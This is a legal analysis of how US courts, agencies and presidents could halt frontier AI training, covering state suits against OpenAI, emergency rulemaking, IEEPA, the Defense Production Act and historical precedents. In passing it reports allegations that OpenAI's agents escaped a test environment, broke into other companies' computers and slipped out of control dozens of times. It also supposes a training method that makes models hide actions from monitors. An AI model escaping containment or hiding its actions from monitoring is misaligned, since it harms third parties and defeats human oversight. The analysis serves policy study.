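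California's reporting law, SB 53, gives the attorney general no express power to stop a training run. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, such as failing to report an incident or follow its own published safety framework. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI might face millions of dollars in fines and that the company said it was confident it had complied. SB 53 does let employees who suffer retaliation for reporting dangers seek an injunction, so the legislature could presumably have authorized injunctions for safety violations too.

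The state could probably get around this gap. California's Unfair Competition Law allows injunctions against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and courts treat a breach of almost any other law as an unlawful practice. A court might therefore order a developer that ignored its SB 53 framework to follow it. But the order would halt a training run only if the framework, which the developer writes, required a halt.

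In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from deploying a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would have let the attorney general seek an injunction, but it did not restrict training. The final version is closer to California's law, with disclosure duties and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's attorney general can also seek an injunction on five days' notice under an older statute, Executive Law 63(12), but only against repeated illegal acts in business.

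In practice, states have turned to general consumer and nuisance law. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed the first state lawsuit against OpenAI on June 1, 2026 (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). Its ten counts include deceptive trade practices, product liability and public nuisance, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*.

OpenAI moved the case to federal court because the complaint mentioned a federal children's privacy law (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). Florida asked on July 10 to have it sent back. The state called OpenAI's move an attempt to delay the case (Mealey's, *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It*, 2026). The argument over which court should hear the case took much of the summer, and the federal judge had returned it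 to state court by mid-September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026).

On September 28, 119 days after suing, Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Florida argued in its motion that OpenAI's leaders had publicly endorsed such a restriction and "have asked the government to tie them to the mast" (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). OpenAI replied that it wanted policies for the whole industry rather than one company (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

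Altman's public support for slowing down doesn't prove that OpenAI broke Florida law. The request is also weak because "independent safety guardrails" could mean many things, and Florida's courts, like federal ones, must describe in reasonable detail what an injunction forbids. OpenAI had already paused its most advanced training when Florida filed the motion, which made the need look less urgent, but training restarted three days later. The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

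California took longer to sue. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena on September 30 and filed suit on November 16, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The suit came 118 days after OpenAI announced the hack. The complaint's cover page cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, not SB 53. It requests an injunction but not a TRO.

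OpenAI may have caused some of the delay. California Attorney General Bonta accuses the company of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. He also alleges in the complaint that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and he objects to the removal of safeguards during both training and testing. He could therefore ask for limits on training itself. OpenAI's spokesman told reporters that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem at every major lab (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). That is a reason for broader regulation, but a weak defence if OpenAI's own conduct was unlawful.

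California's courts are fairly favourable to a government plaintiff. If the state shows that it will probably prove that a company broke a law that provides for injunctions, the judge presumes that the potential harm to the public outweighs the potential harm to the company. The state used this rule against Uber and Lyft in 2020, in a case about whether their drivers were employees. It won a preliminary injunction about three months after suing, but an appeals court suspended it before it took effect.

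Four nonprofits tried the same route on November 12, when they asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups base their right to sue on having diverted resources from other work. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar injury in 2023, so the San Francisco court may accept this one. But a judge would also have to find a basis for halting each of the five companies' work. The 2010 drilling moratorium failed largely because the government couldn't justify halting each of 33 rigs.

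| Case | Legal basis | From request to first order | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pullman strike, 1894 | Power to protect commerce and mail | Same day | Supreme Court upheld it |
| Pentagon Papers, 1971 | No specific statute | Same day | Supreme Court refused an injunction after 15 days |
| *The Progressive*, 1979 | Atomic Energy Act | 1 day | Government gave up after six months |
| West Coast ports, 2002 | Taft-Hartley Act | Same day | Both sides settled |
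| Florida and OpenAI, 2026 | Consumer and nuisance law | No order after two months | Pending |

The federal cases went quickly, partly because the government asked for emergency relief right away. Neither Florida nor California did, and a long delay may make a judge doubt that the harm is immediate.

### Is training a form of speech?

A developer could also argue that a halt violates the First Amendment. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which block speech before it happens, so the government would face a much heavier burden if training counted as speech.

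There is a reasonable argument that the rule against prior restraints applies to a training halt. Developers choose what a model learns from and shape how it answers, much as an editor shapes a publication. The Supreme Court said in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) that creating and distributing information are both speech. The government couldn't avoid the rule by stopping an author from writing a book instead of stopping the publisher from printing it. On this view, a training halt similarly prevents a company from producing what it wants to say.

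The opposing view is that training is an industrial process and publishes nothing. The government can also regulate conduct for reasons unrelated to speech, even if speech suffers. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop as a public nuisance because of prostitution on the premises, even though this also stopped book sales. An order to stop training because agents keep breaking into other companies' computers looks similar.

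No court seems to have decided whether training an AI model counts as speech under the First Amendment. The existing disputes concern what chatbots tell their users. In 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. OpenAI has since raised a First Amendment defence against a widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A ruling that chatbot answers are speech would help developers but wouldn't settle whether training is too.

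The view that training is conduct seems stronger for now, at least when the danger lies in what the model does. The government would have a harder case if its concern were that the finished model might explain how to make a biological weapon. It would then be objecting to information, as it did with the hydrogen bomb article, and would probably need evidence as specific as Bethe's.

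## Emergency rules without public comment: the 2021 workplace vaccination standard

An injunction against OpenAI would leave every other developer free to keep training. To stop them all at once, a federal agency would have to issue a rule, and skip the usual public comment to finish in time. The best-known recent attempt at an emergency rule is the 2021 standard that required large employers to have their workers vaccinated or tested for COVID-19. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) took 57 days to produce it. An appeals court suspended it one day after publication, and the Supreme Court blocked it in January 2022, finding that Congress probably hadn't given OSHA the necessary power.

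### How long a rule normally takes

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) requires an ordinary rule to go through public comment and then wait 30 days before taking effect. The Congressional Review Act extends the wait to 60 days for a major rule, generally one likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. A rule halting frontier training would almost certainly be major.

Agencies usually allow 30 to 60 days for public comments. Even if officials wrote both the proposal and the final rule overnight, the process would take three or four months, and some training runs would start and finish in that time. Significant rules often take more than a year, because staff have to gather evidence and review the comments.

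The closest the US government has come to a rule on AI training was only a reporting requirement, and it moved even more slowly. In October 2023, President Biden told the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers about their largest training runs. The department proposed a rule in September 2024 but hadn't finalized it when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

### What counts as good cause

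The APA has two good-cause provisions, both in 5 U.S.C. 553. Section 553(b)(B) lets an agency skip notice and comment if it finds them "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest" and gives its reasons in the rule. Section 553(d)(3) lets it skip the 30-day wait before a rule takes effect. An agency that uses both usually issues an interim final rule, which binds people immediately while the agency collects comments for a permanent version.

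Some courts excuse agencies more readily from the 30-day wait before a rule takes effect than from taking public comments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025). These courts weigh the need for speed against the time people need to prepare. When agencies wrongly skipped the wait, two appeals courts simply delayed the rule by the missing 30 days, whereas courts often strike down a rule if the agency wrongly skipped comments.

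In January 2012, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued an interim rule to help Navistar, a truck engine maker. Navistar had relied on a technology that failed to meet an emissions limit, although the EPA had given the industry nine years to prepare. The rule let Navistar keep selling the engines if it paid a penalty of $1,919 on each. Competitors that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on cleaner engines sued.

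In *Mack Trucks, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Brown (2012) wrote for the federal appeals court in Washington that the exception must be "narrowly construed and only reluctantly countenanced". The court struck down the rule 133 days after the EPA issued it, because the only emergency was the threat to Navistar's profits. Brown contrasted this with cases in which delay would endanger aircraft or mine workers.

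A halt to dangerous AI training would fit those safety cases much better, but the agency would still need evidence. In January 2013, the Federal Communications Commission restricted a captioned telephone service without taking comments first because it feared that the fund for the calls would run out of money. In *Sorenson Communications Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, Brown (2014) refused to defer to the commission on whether it had good cause. The commission had said only that there "could be insufficient funds", and hadn't shown when the money would run out, whether that would happen before a comment period could end, or why it couldn't raise contributions in the meantime.

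An AI agency would have to answer similar questions. It could explain the urgency fairly easily, since a training run that ends in six weeks would finish before a 60-day comment period closed. It would have more difficulty showing that the finished model was likely to cause serious harm, and that orders to one or two companies wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

Agencies have won in court when they could point to actual injuries. The Congressional Research Service describes a case in which the FAA imposed safety rules on Hawaiian helicopter operators after seven fatal accidents in nine months. Agencies also have to act promptly. Several courts have held that a delay of six to eight months undermined the agency's claim of an emergency, so a rule that relied on the July 2026 Hugging Face hack would be harder to defend by early 2027.

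The exception also covers rules that companies could defeat if they heard about them in advance. In the 1970s, a special appeals court let the government impose oil price controls without public comment because advance notice might have led sellers to raise prices first. AI developers could respond to a proposed halt by speeding up their training runs or moving weights abroad. But judges later refused to assume that energy companies would rush to build projects before stricter permit rules took effect, since construction takes years to plan. Speeding up a training run takes longer than raising a price but less time than planning a construction project. The government's argument would be much stronger if it could show that developers had spare chips available.

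Because there are so few frontier developers, an agency might also be able to skip publishing a proposal. It can do this if it names everyone the rule will bind and makes sure they have actual notice. Brown warned in *Mack Trucks* that this notice must be as informative as a published one. The agency could send a full draft to every known developer and ask for replies within a few days, since the APA sets no minimum comment period. Nobody seems to have tried this on an industry as large as AI, and the rule wouldn't bind a developer the agency had overlooked.

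### How often agencies skip comments

GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) estimated that agencies published about 35% of major rules and 44% of other rules from 2003 to 2010 without first proposing them. For 77% of those major rules, agencies cited good cause for skipping the proposal.

GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) found a much lower share, with 128 such rules among the 1,177 major ones that agencies issued between January 20, 2013, and January 20, 2025, or about 11%. However, this count includes only rules that agencies labelled interim final or direct final (direct final rules are for changes that agencies expect to be uncontroversial), so the drop from 35% to 11% doesn't show that agencies became more cautious. Of the 128 rules, 116 were interim final, and agencies cited good cause for 82 of those. More than half of the 128 came out in 2020 and 2021, during the pandemic.

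Neither count covers Trump's second term. In its first six months, six science agencies issued roughly 600 final rules and skipped public comment on 182 of them, according to the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists (2025). That share, about 30%, includes minor rules, so it isn't directly comparable with the figures for major ones.

An agency with weak grounds for skipping public comments can sometimes avoid a ruling by collecting them afterwards. On July 3, 2025, the EPA issued an interim rule giving steel mills more time to meet pollution limits. Environmental groups challenged it, but the EPA took comments and issued a final version on December 3. In July 2026, the court dismissed the complaint about the missing comments as moot because it could no longer provide a useful remedy (*Clean Air Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Rao, 2026). In *Mack Trucks*, by contrast,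 the EPA was still working on its final rule when the court struck down the interim one.

Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026) argue in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* that such rules can achieve their purpose before any court reviews them. The steel mill rule was in effect for five months before the final version replaced it, longer than many training runs last. A government couldn't count on that much time with AI developers, who would ask for a stay immediately. The challengers to OSHA's vaccination standard got one in a day.

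### From announcement to suspension

President Biden announced the vaccination requirement on September 9, 2021. Workplace safety law has its own emergency procedure, so OSHA didn't have to rely on the APA's good-cause exception. Under 29 U.S.C. 655(c), OSHA can issue an emergency temporary standard if workers face "grave danger" from a harmful substance or a new hazard and the standard is necessary to protect them. The standard takes effect on publication, and OSHA then has six months to issue a permanent one.

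OSHA's *COVID-19 Vaccination and Testing; Emergency Temporary Standard* (2021) required employers with at least 100 employees to mandate vaccination or let workers choose regular testing and a face covering instead. It would have covered about 84 million employees, according to *Unpacking Supreme Court Justices' Reasoning in Vaccine Mandate Decisions* (Perry and Larkin, 2022).

| Date | Event | Days since announcement |
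|---|---|---|
| September 9, 2021 | Biden announces the requirement | 0 |
| October 12 | OSHA sends a draft to the White House for review | 33 |
| November 5 | OSHA publishes the standard, which takes effect | 57 |
| November 6 | Appeals court in New Orleans suspends it | 58 |
| December 17 | Appeals court in Cincinnati reinstates it | 99 |
| January 13, 2022 | Supreme Court suspends it | 126 |

The law sends challenges to these standards directly to the appeals courts, as aviation law does with FAA orders. Challengers could file in any of several regions, and the court in New Orleans suspended the standard over a weekend. A lottery then sent all the cases to Cincinnati, where a panel voted two to one to lift the suspension. A new AI law could prevent some of these conflicts between courts by naming a single court to hear every challenge.

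Even without the lawsuits, the standard would have changed little on its first day. Employers had until December 6 to make unvaccinated workers wear face coverings (AIHA, *OSHA Releases Emergency Temporary Standard on COVID-19, Effective Nov. 5*, 2021) and until January to start testing. After the December ruling, OSHA promised not to penalise anyone before January 10. The standard was legally in effect for a total of about 28 days, and OSHA was ready to enforce it for only the last three.

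### Why the emergency power wasn't enough

In *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022), six Supreme Court justices thought the challengers would probably prove that OSHA lacked the authority to issue the standard at all. The decision didn't depend on how quickly OSHA had acted or on the lack of public comment. Congress had told OSHA to make workplaces safe, and the majority saw COVID-19 as a danger that people faced everywhere, including at home and at sports events. OSHA had never adopted such a broad public health measure in its 50 years. The majority applied the major questions doctrine, which required clear permission from Congress, and found none.

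The three dissenters had a reasonable argument from the wording of the law, since the virus was new and dangerous and people were catching it at work. But the majority read the emergency provision as part of a statute about occupational hazards. On that reading, an emergency let OSHA act faster against those hazards but didn't give it authority over other kinds.

The government also told the Court that the standard would save more than 6,500 lives. The majority replied that it was the role of elected officials, not the Court, "to weigh such tradeoffs". This suggests that even a very large danger from AI would not persuade judges to overlook a missing statute.

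On the same day, the Court allowed a similar rule to go ahead. The Department of Health and Human Services had published a vaccination requirement for health-care staff on November 5, alongside OSHA's standard, and had also skipped prior comments, relying on the good-cause exception. Congress had authorised the department to set health and safety conditions for hospitals and other providers that take money from Medicare and Medicaid, two large public health insurance programmes. In *Biden v. Missouri*, five justices held that this power covered the rule. They also accepted that the department had good cause, even though it had spent two months preparing the rule.

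The two rules dealt with the same virus and reached the Court together, so they are unusually easy to compare. The department won mainly because its statute gave stronger support for its rule, although the rule was also narrower.

### Which agency could write a rule for AI training?

OSHA is a poor candidate for halting AI training. The Supreme Court said the agency could still regulate COVID-19 where a job created a special risk, such as in laboratories that study the virus. But a dangerous AI model threatens the public much more than the engineers who train it.

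The Commerce Department could issue an export rule without showing good cause, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts such rules from the APA's comment requirements. Such a rule wouldn't cover training inside the United States, though. The department's 2024 proposal to make companies report their training runs relied on the Defense Production Act, but the power it used, to collect information from industry, is a weak basis for banning those runs.

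The Federal Trade Commission can write rules against unfair business practices as well as bring cases, but its statute adds steps to the APA's rulemaking process, including the opportunity for an informal hearing for interested parties. The commission would probably do better to bring a case against one company.

The health-care rule suggests another approach, attaching conditions to federal money. Agencies that buy AI services could require a developer to pause dangerous training to keep its contracts. The APA doesn't require public comment on rules about government contracts, though a separate procurement law usually does, except in urgent cases. This approach would be easier to defend than a general ban, but a frontier developer could refuse the contracts and continue its training run, whereas most hospitals can't afford to give up Medicare.

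The government might also invoke the APA's exemption for military and foreign affairs. Hart-Curran and Kranz describe a recent case in which a federal court in Washington rejected a broad version of this argument. The Justice Department had used it to defend new procedures for immigration appeals, and the court noted that the same reasoning would exempt almost any immigration rule. Even if a court accepted the exemption for AI, it would only allow the agency to skip public comment, and the agency would still need a law authorizing it to stop training.

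No existing statute clearly authorizes an agency to halt AI training, so an emergency rule that did so would probably fail for the same reason as OSHA's. The government could argue that a 60-day halt at a few companies is a much smaller step than a requirement for 84 million workers, but no agency has ever claimed the power to order one.

### Why a rule takes longer to write than a letter

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June 2026 letter had one recipient and named two models, but a rule has to define everyone it covers. A limit based on computing power, for example, would have to specify whether reinforcement learning counts towards the total and what happens when two companies train a model together. It might also need exceptions for safety research.

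OSHA faced many questions like these in 2021. It had to decide which employees counted towards the threshold of 100, and it exempted people who worked alone, at home or entirely outdoors. The standard and its explanation filled about 150 pages of the Federal Register, compared with two pages for the FAA's order grounding the 737 MAX.

The agency must also justify applying the rule to everyone it covers, and the first drilling moratorium failed on this point. A major rule normally goes to the White House for review, with an estimate of its costs and benefits. That review took 20 of OSHA's 57 days. Agencies can leave out some of the economic analysis in an emergency, and often did during the pandemic. GAO found such analysis in only a third of the interim rules that responded to COVID-19, compared with 93% of pre-pandemic ones.

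Some rules are much quicker. In 1979, the FAA banned foreign DC-10s overnight by emergency regulation. It helped that the name of an aircraft model is already a precise definition. In April 2025, the Energy Department repealed a rule on shower heads six days after Trump ordered it to. Hart-Curran and Kranz note that the department gave no reason except the president's instruction. Nobody sued, perhaps because almost all shower heads already met the old standard.

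Within a few days, an agency could probably draft a bare 60-day ban on training runs above a set size. But developers would certainly sue, and a few pages of reasons might not convince a judge that every run above the limit was dangerous.

### When a rule is the better choice

A rule makes more sense than a letter to one company when many developers are doing the same dangerous thing. Suppose researchers discovered that a common training method caused models to hide their actions from monitoring software. A letter to one company would stop its run while its competitors kept using the method. That company would have a strong reason to fight the letter and could fairly complain that the government had singled it out.

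Since there are few frontier developers, an agency with the necessary power could send an order to each of them on the same day. This would be faster than a rule, but it could miss a company that was training in secret or had just entered the field. Each recipient might also negotiate its own terms, as Anthropic did in June. A public rule would apply the same terms to everyone, so a developer that stopped would know its competitors had to stop too.

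Officials could combine the two, as the Commerce Department has done with chip exports. They would first send orders to the known developers, then issue an interim rule a few weeks later. If the agency then took comments and finished a permanent rule within a few months, the steel mill case suggests that complaints about skipping comments on the interim rule might become moot.

If Congress gave an agency power over training, the agency could do most of the slow work before an emergency. It could take public comment on the definitions and exceptions, then adopt a rule that would take effect only if officials made a specific finding of danger. In a crisis, officials would have to document only that finding.

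## Presidential emergency and national-security powers

A president can act faster than an agency that has to write a rule. On February 1, 2025, President Trump used emergency powers to order tariffs on goods from Canada, Mexico and China, and the tariffs on China took effect three days later. The Supreme Court ruled against them in February 2026 because the statute he had relied on didn't authorise tariffs. A president who ordered an AI developer to stop training would also need a statute that authorised the order.

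Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president can declare an emergency in less than a day by signing a proclamation or executive order. The president must name the statutes he plans to use. Congress can vote to end the emergency, but the president can veto the resolution. Unless ended sooner, the emergency lasts a year, and the president can renew it.

A president who declares an emergency gains only the powers that Congress has provided by statute, not a general power over private companies. There are more than 100 of these powers, on subjects from military construction to health care, and none appears to mention AI training.

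### IEEPA and foreign interests

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the main legal basis for US economic sanctions. After declaring an emergency, the president can block or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The order can take effect immediately, without public comment. Anyone who wilfully violates it faces up to 20 years in prison.

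The emergency must concern an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. Judges rarely question a president's judgement about this. The president might not need a new declaration, because Barack Obama declared an emergency over foreign cyberattacks in 2015 and his successors have kept extending it. But the Hugging Face hack of July 2026 would fit the foreign-threat requirement badly, since an American company's models carried it out during an American company's test. The president would have a better case if Chinese spies were trying to steal a model's weights.

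The property requirement is harder to meet. Government lawyers could point to foreign investors, such as Japan's SoftBank in OpenAI and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund in Anthropic. The Treasury defines a foreign interest very broadly, including indirect interests, and courts have accepted broad readings in terrorism cases.

The developer would answer that shareholders own shares in a company, not its chips or weights. Treasury practice gives this some support, because sanctions on investors automatically block a company only if sanctioned investors own at least half of it. If any foreign shareholding were enough, a president could use IEEPA to control almost every large company in the United States, and a court would probably want clearer permission from Congress before accepting that.

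The government can use IEEPA to shut down an American organisation overnight. In February 2006, the Treasury froze the assets of KindHearts, an Ohio charity, while it investigated suspected links to the Palestinian group Hamas. KindHearts couldn't spend its money, so it had to stop work. In August 2009, a federal judge ruled that the government had violated the charity's constitutional rights. A similar freeze would stop a training run quickly, because the developer couldn't pay its staff or its electricity bills. But the Treasury had accused KindHearts of helping a foreign terrorist group, and a developer whose only foreign connection was a few investors would have a much better defence.

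IEEPA would work best against a foreign developer that rented computing power in the United States. The Commerce Department relied on the statute in January 2024 when it proposed making American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large AI models. The proposal would not have halted training, but the foreign interest was obvious.

IEEPA also exempts informational materials. Under the exemption, which Congress added in 1988 and widened in 1994, a president can't use the statute to regulate, even indirectly, the import or export of publications, films, photographs and similar material in any format. The exemption doesn't cover some material under export controls. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued over the June 2026 letter, claimed that a model's answers were informational materials.

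The exemption would probably be less useful to a developer challenging a halt to training. A training run inside the United States doesn't import or export anything, at least while the weights stay in the country. The developer might argue that the halt indirectly restricts the import of foreign books and web pages it collects for training, but that argument seems weak because the developer could still collect them.

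### Can the Defense Production Act forbid work?

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to direct private industry towards military needs. A president doesn't have to declare an emergency to use it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with it on February 24, 2026, when the company refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. However, Hegseth wanted to force Anthropic to supply its technology, while a halt would mean forcing companies to stop training.

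Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, describes two powers of compulsion in the act. The government regularly uses the priorities power to move its own orders to the front of a company's queue. The allocation power, which is broader and largely untested, lets the president distribute materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary for national defence.

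Bullock and colleagues suggested two ways to use these powers against dangerous AI development. The government could allocate scarce chips only to developers that met its safety requirements, or it could order the others to put different work ahead of frontier models. They thought either would be a more aggressive use of the act than any before.

Officials might have a better chance with a very large order for computing time. If the Pentagon needed thousands of chips to look for weaknesses in military software, it could place a priority order with the cloud company hosting the training run. The cloud company might have to take chips away from the developer to fill the order. Companies normally have 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject such an order, but the regulations shorten this to hours in some emergencies. By default, a company can refuse to provide a service it doesn't normally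 supply, but a business that rents out computing power would have difficulty arguing this.

This approach would be expensive, and it would work only if the cloud company had no spare chips. The Pentagon would also need a real use for the computing time. If officials had written to each other about stopping the run, a judge might well conclude that the order was a pretext.

Critics of President Biden's AI reporting requirements argued that the act concerns production, not restriction. Bullock and colleagues found that argument legally dubious, and the government has used the act to impose at least one recent restriction. In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocation power to stop companies exporting certain masks and gloves without its approval. It published its rule a week after Trump told it to act. But the agency wanted to keep those supplies for American hospitals,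 which is close to the act's original purpose. To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must also find that it is scarce and essential to national defence. Advanced chips might meet that test, but the danger of a training run does not make any material scarce.

The act is more useful for getting information. Section 705 lets the government obtain it "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". By January 29, 2024, the Commerce Department had used the section to require the AI reports Biden ordered, months before it proposed a formal rule. The department had mostly used the section for occasional surveys of defence-related industries, and its last survey of the AI industry was in 1994. A demand for one developer's training logs would be narrower than the continuing reports Biden ordered, and would help officials gather evidence for a halt under another law.

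Section 708 of the act could help developers stop training together. The president can approve voluntary agreements that serve national defence, and the companies that sign them then have a defence against antitrust lawsuits over what they do under the agreement. Bullock and colleagues thought developers could use this to agree on a pause, or on a limit to how fast their training runs grow. A company could refuse to sign, so section 708 can't be used to force a halt.

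The act's main powers were due to expire at the end of September 2026, and it is unclear whether Congress renewed the ones that compel companies. On October 8, Trump announced up to $150 million for oil refineries under the act's funding provisions, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). That suggests an extension but doesn't prove one, and a government lawyer would have to settle the point before drafting anything.

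Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have used an ever-wider definition of national defence to subsidise favoured industries. A company that receives a subsidy has no reason to sue, so this history is only weak evidence that courts would accept an equally wide definition in an order to stop work.

### Section 706 and the internet

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is sometimes called the president's internet kill switch. It lets a president close radio stations after proclaiming a national emergency. The president can close wire communication facilities, which probably include internet cables, only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. The government has to compensate the owners.

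Bullock and colleagues placed section 706 of the Communications Act among the less promising powers for overseeing AI. A president could argue that a data centre is a facility for wire communication because it sends and receives data over cables. But most of the computation in a training run happens between chips inside the building, and Congress wrote the law with telephone and telegraph networks in mind. The president would also have to claim that the country was at war or might soon be.

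A narrower order might be easier to defend. If agents had escaped from a test environment, as OpenAI's did in July, the president could order the company's internet provider to disconnect the data centre. This would contain the agents still inside without necessarily stopping the training, but it would not affect copies that had already left. No president seems to have used section 706 against the internet.

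### The steel mills, 1952

A president might claim that the Constitution itself allows him to stop a dangerous training run. Harry Truman made that kind of claim during the Korean War. On the evening of April 8, 1952, less than two hours before steelworkers were due to strike, he announced that the government was taking over most of the country's steel mills.

The companies' lawyers went to a judge's home that night. Another judge held a hearing the next day but refused to issue a temporary restraining order. The companies' managers kept running the mills for the government.

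On April 29, 21 days after the seizure, Judge David Pine ruled it illegal. A government lawyer had told him that only elections and impeachment could limit the president's power in an emergency. An appeals court suspended Pine's injunction the next day. The Supreme Court agreed on May 3 to hear the case, and on June 2 it ruled against Truman 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Truman returned the mills that day, 55 days after seizing them.

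Truman had not relied on any particular statute. He could have used the Taft-Hartley Act to seek a court order delaying the strike, as George W. Bush later did with the West Coast ports. The Defense Production Act also let the government acquire property, but Truman hadn't met its conditions for doing so.

Courts still use the test that Justice Robert Jackson set out in a separate opinion. A president has the most power when Congress has authorised his action and the least when he goes against its wishes. If Congress hasn't addressed the subject, the extent of his power is uncertain. Jackson thought Truman had gone against Congress, which in 1947 had considered letting presidents seize factories in labour disputes and decided not to.

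A president who halted AI training would be in a slightly better position than Truman was, because Congress hasn't rejected such a power as clearly. Bills can fail for many reasons, so the fact that none has passed is only weak evidence that Congress opposes it. But the president would still be asking judges to approve an order to a private company that no statute authorised, and they refused to do that for Truman even during the Korean War.

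### WeChat and TikTok, 2020

On August 6, 2020, Trump used IEEPA to order bans on dealings with the Chinese-owned apps TikTok and WeChat, starting in 45 days. He said the Chinese government could use the apps to collect Americans' data. On September 18, the Commerce Department announced that American app stores would have to remove WeChat on September 20. It soon postponed TikTok's removal to September 27 because the app's owner was negotiating a sale.

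Neither removal took effect. WeChat users sued in San Francisco, and Judge Laurel Beeler granted a preliminary injunction on September 19. WeChat was the main way many Chinese Americans kept in touch with family and followed the news, so a ban would have cut off a great deal of speech. Beeler accepted that the government had serious concerns about China, but found little evidence that banning the app for every American user would address them.

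In Washington, DC, Judge Carl Nichols blocked the TikTok removal on September 27, a few hours before the deadline. He relied mainly on IEEPA's exemptions. IEEPA bars the president from regulating, even indirectly, cross-border trade in informational materials, which include the videos that TikTok users share. It also exempts personal communications that don't transfer anything of value. Judges blocked further restrictions on TikTok later that year, and President Biden withdrew both orders in June 2021. Congress passed a law targeting TikTok in 2024.

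The 45-day delay gave the challengers time to prepare and made it harder for the government to claim that a few more weeks would be dangerous. An order to stop training would normally take effect immediately, so the developer would be asking a judge to let training resume. A halt also wouldn't stop millions of users from communicating, and IEEPA's exemptions would be less relevant. The government could still lose for lack of evidence, as it did in Beeler's court.

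### The tariffs, 2025–2026

Trump's tariffs lasted much longer than his app bans, although he used the same statute. His first tariff orders concerned drugs and migration, and in April 2025 he added tariffs on most other countries because of the trade deficit. A group of small importers sued on April 14. The US Court of International Trade ruled against the tariffs on May 28, 116 days after the first orders, but an appeals court suspended the ruling the next day. In August, the appeals court also ruled against the tariffs but left them in place while the government appealed to the Supreme Court.

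On February 20, 2026, 384 days after the first tariff orders, the Supreme Court decided 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA doesn't authorise tariffs. The government had relied on the president's power to "regulate" imports, but the majority didn't think that included a power to tax them. Chief Justice John Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, but only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. The three liberal justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

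The decision doesn't rule out an IEEPA order against AI training, because the statute expressly lets a president "prevent or prohibit" transactions. The dissenters found it odd that a president could ban all imports but not tax them. In an AI case, the main dispute would be whether the transaction involved foreign-owned property. A president who claimed that a few foreign shareholders gave him control over American AI development would be making the kind of novel claim the Court had just rejected.

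Trump ordered new tariffs under a different trade law on the day he lost in court. If a court blocked an order to halt AI training, a president may not have a better statute to use.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons and surveillance led to two court cases with opposite results. The government used its powers over its own purchases, which are much stronger than its powers over private research, and didn't try to stop Anthropic from building models. Even so, the cases are the best recent evidence of how courts treat a sudden national-security order against a frontier developer.

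At the meeting on February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic refused. At 3:47 pm on the 27th, Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using the company's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that military contractors could no longer do any business with it. Some agencies blocked Claude that day.

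A four-page memorandum explaining the risk followed, dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. Anthropic received a letter the next day. Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court, so it filed two cases on March 9.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin considered the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 and the two social media posts. She granted a preliminary injunction on March 26, 17 days after Anthropic sued. The Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) suspended all three actions but left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier by lawful means. Lin delayed the injunction for seven days, and it took effect on April 2, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The government appealed but didn't ask for an emergency stay.

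On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. In the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had violated due process by not giving Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. The government admitted that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with the company.

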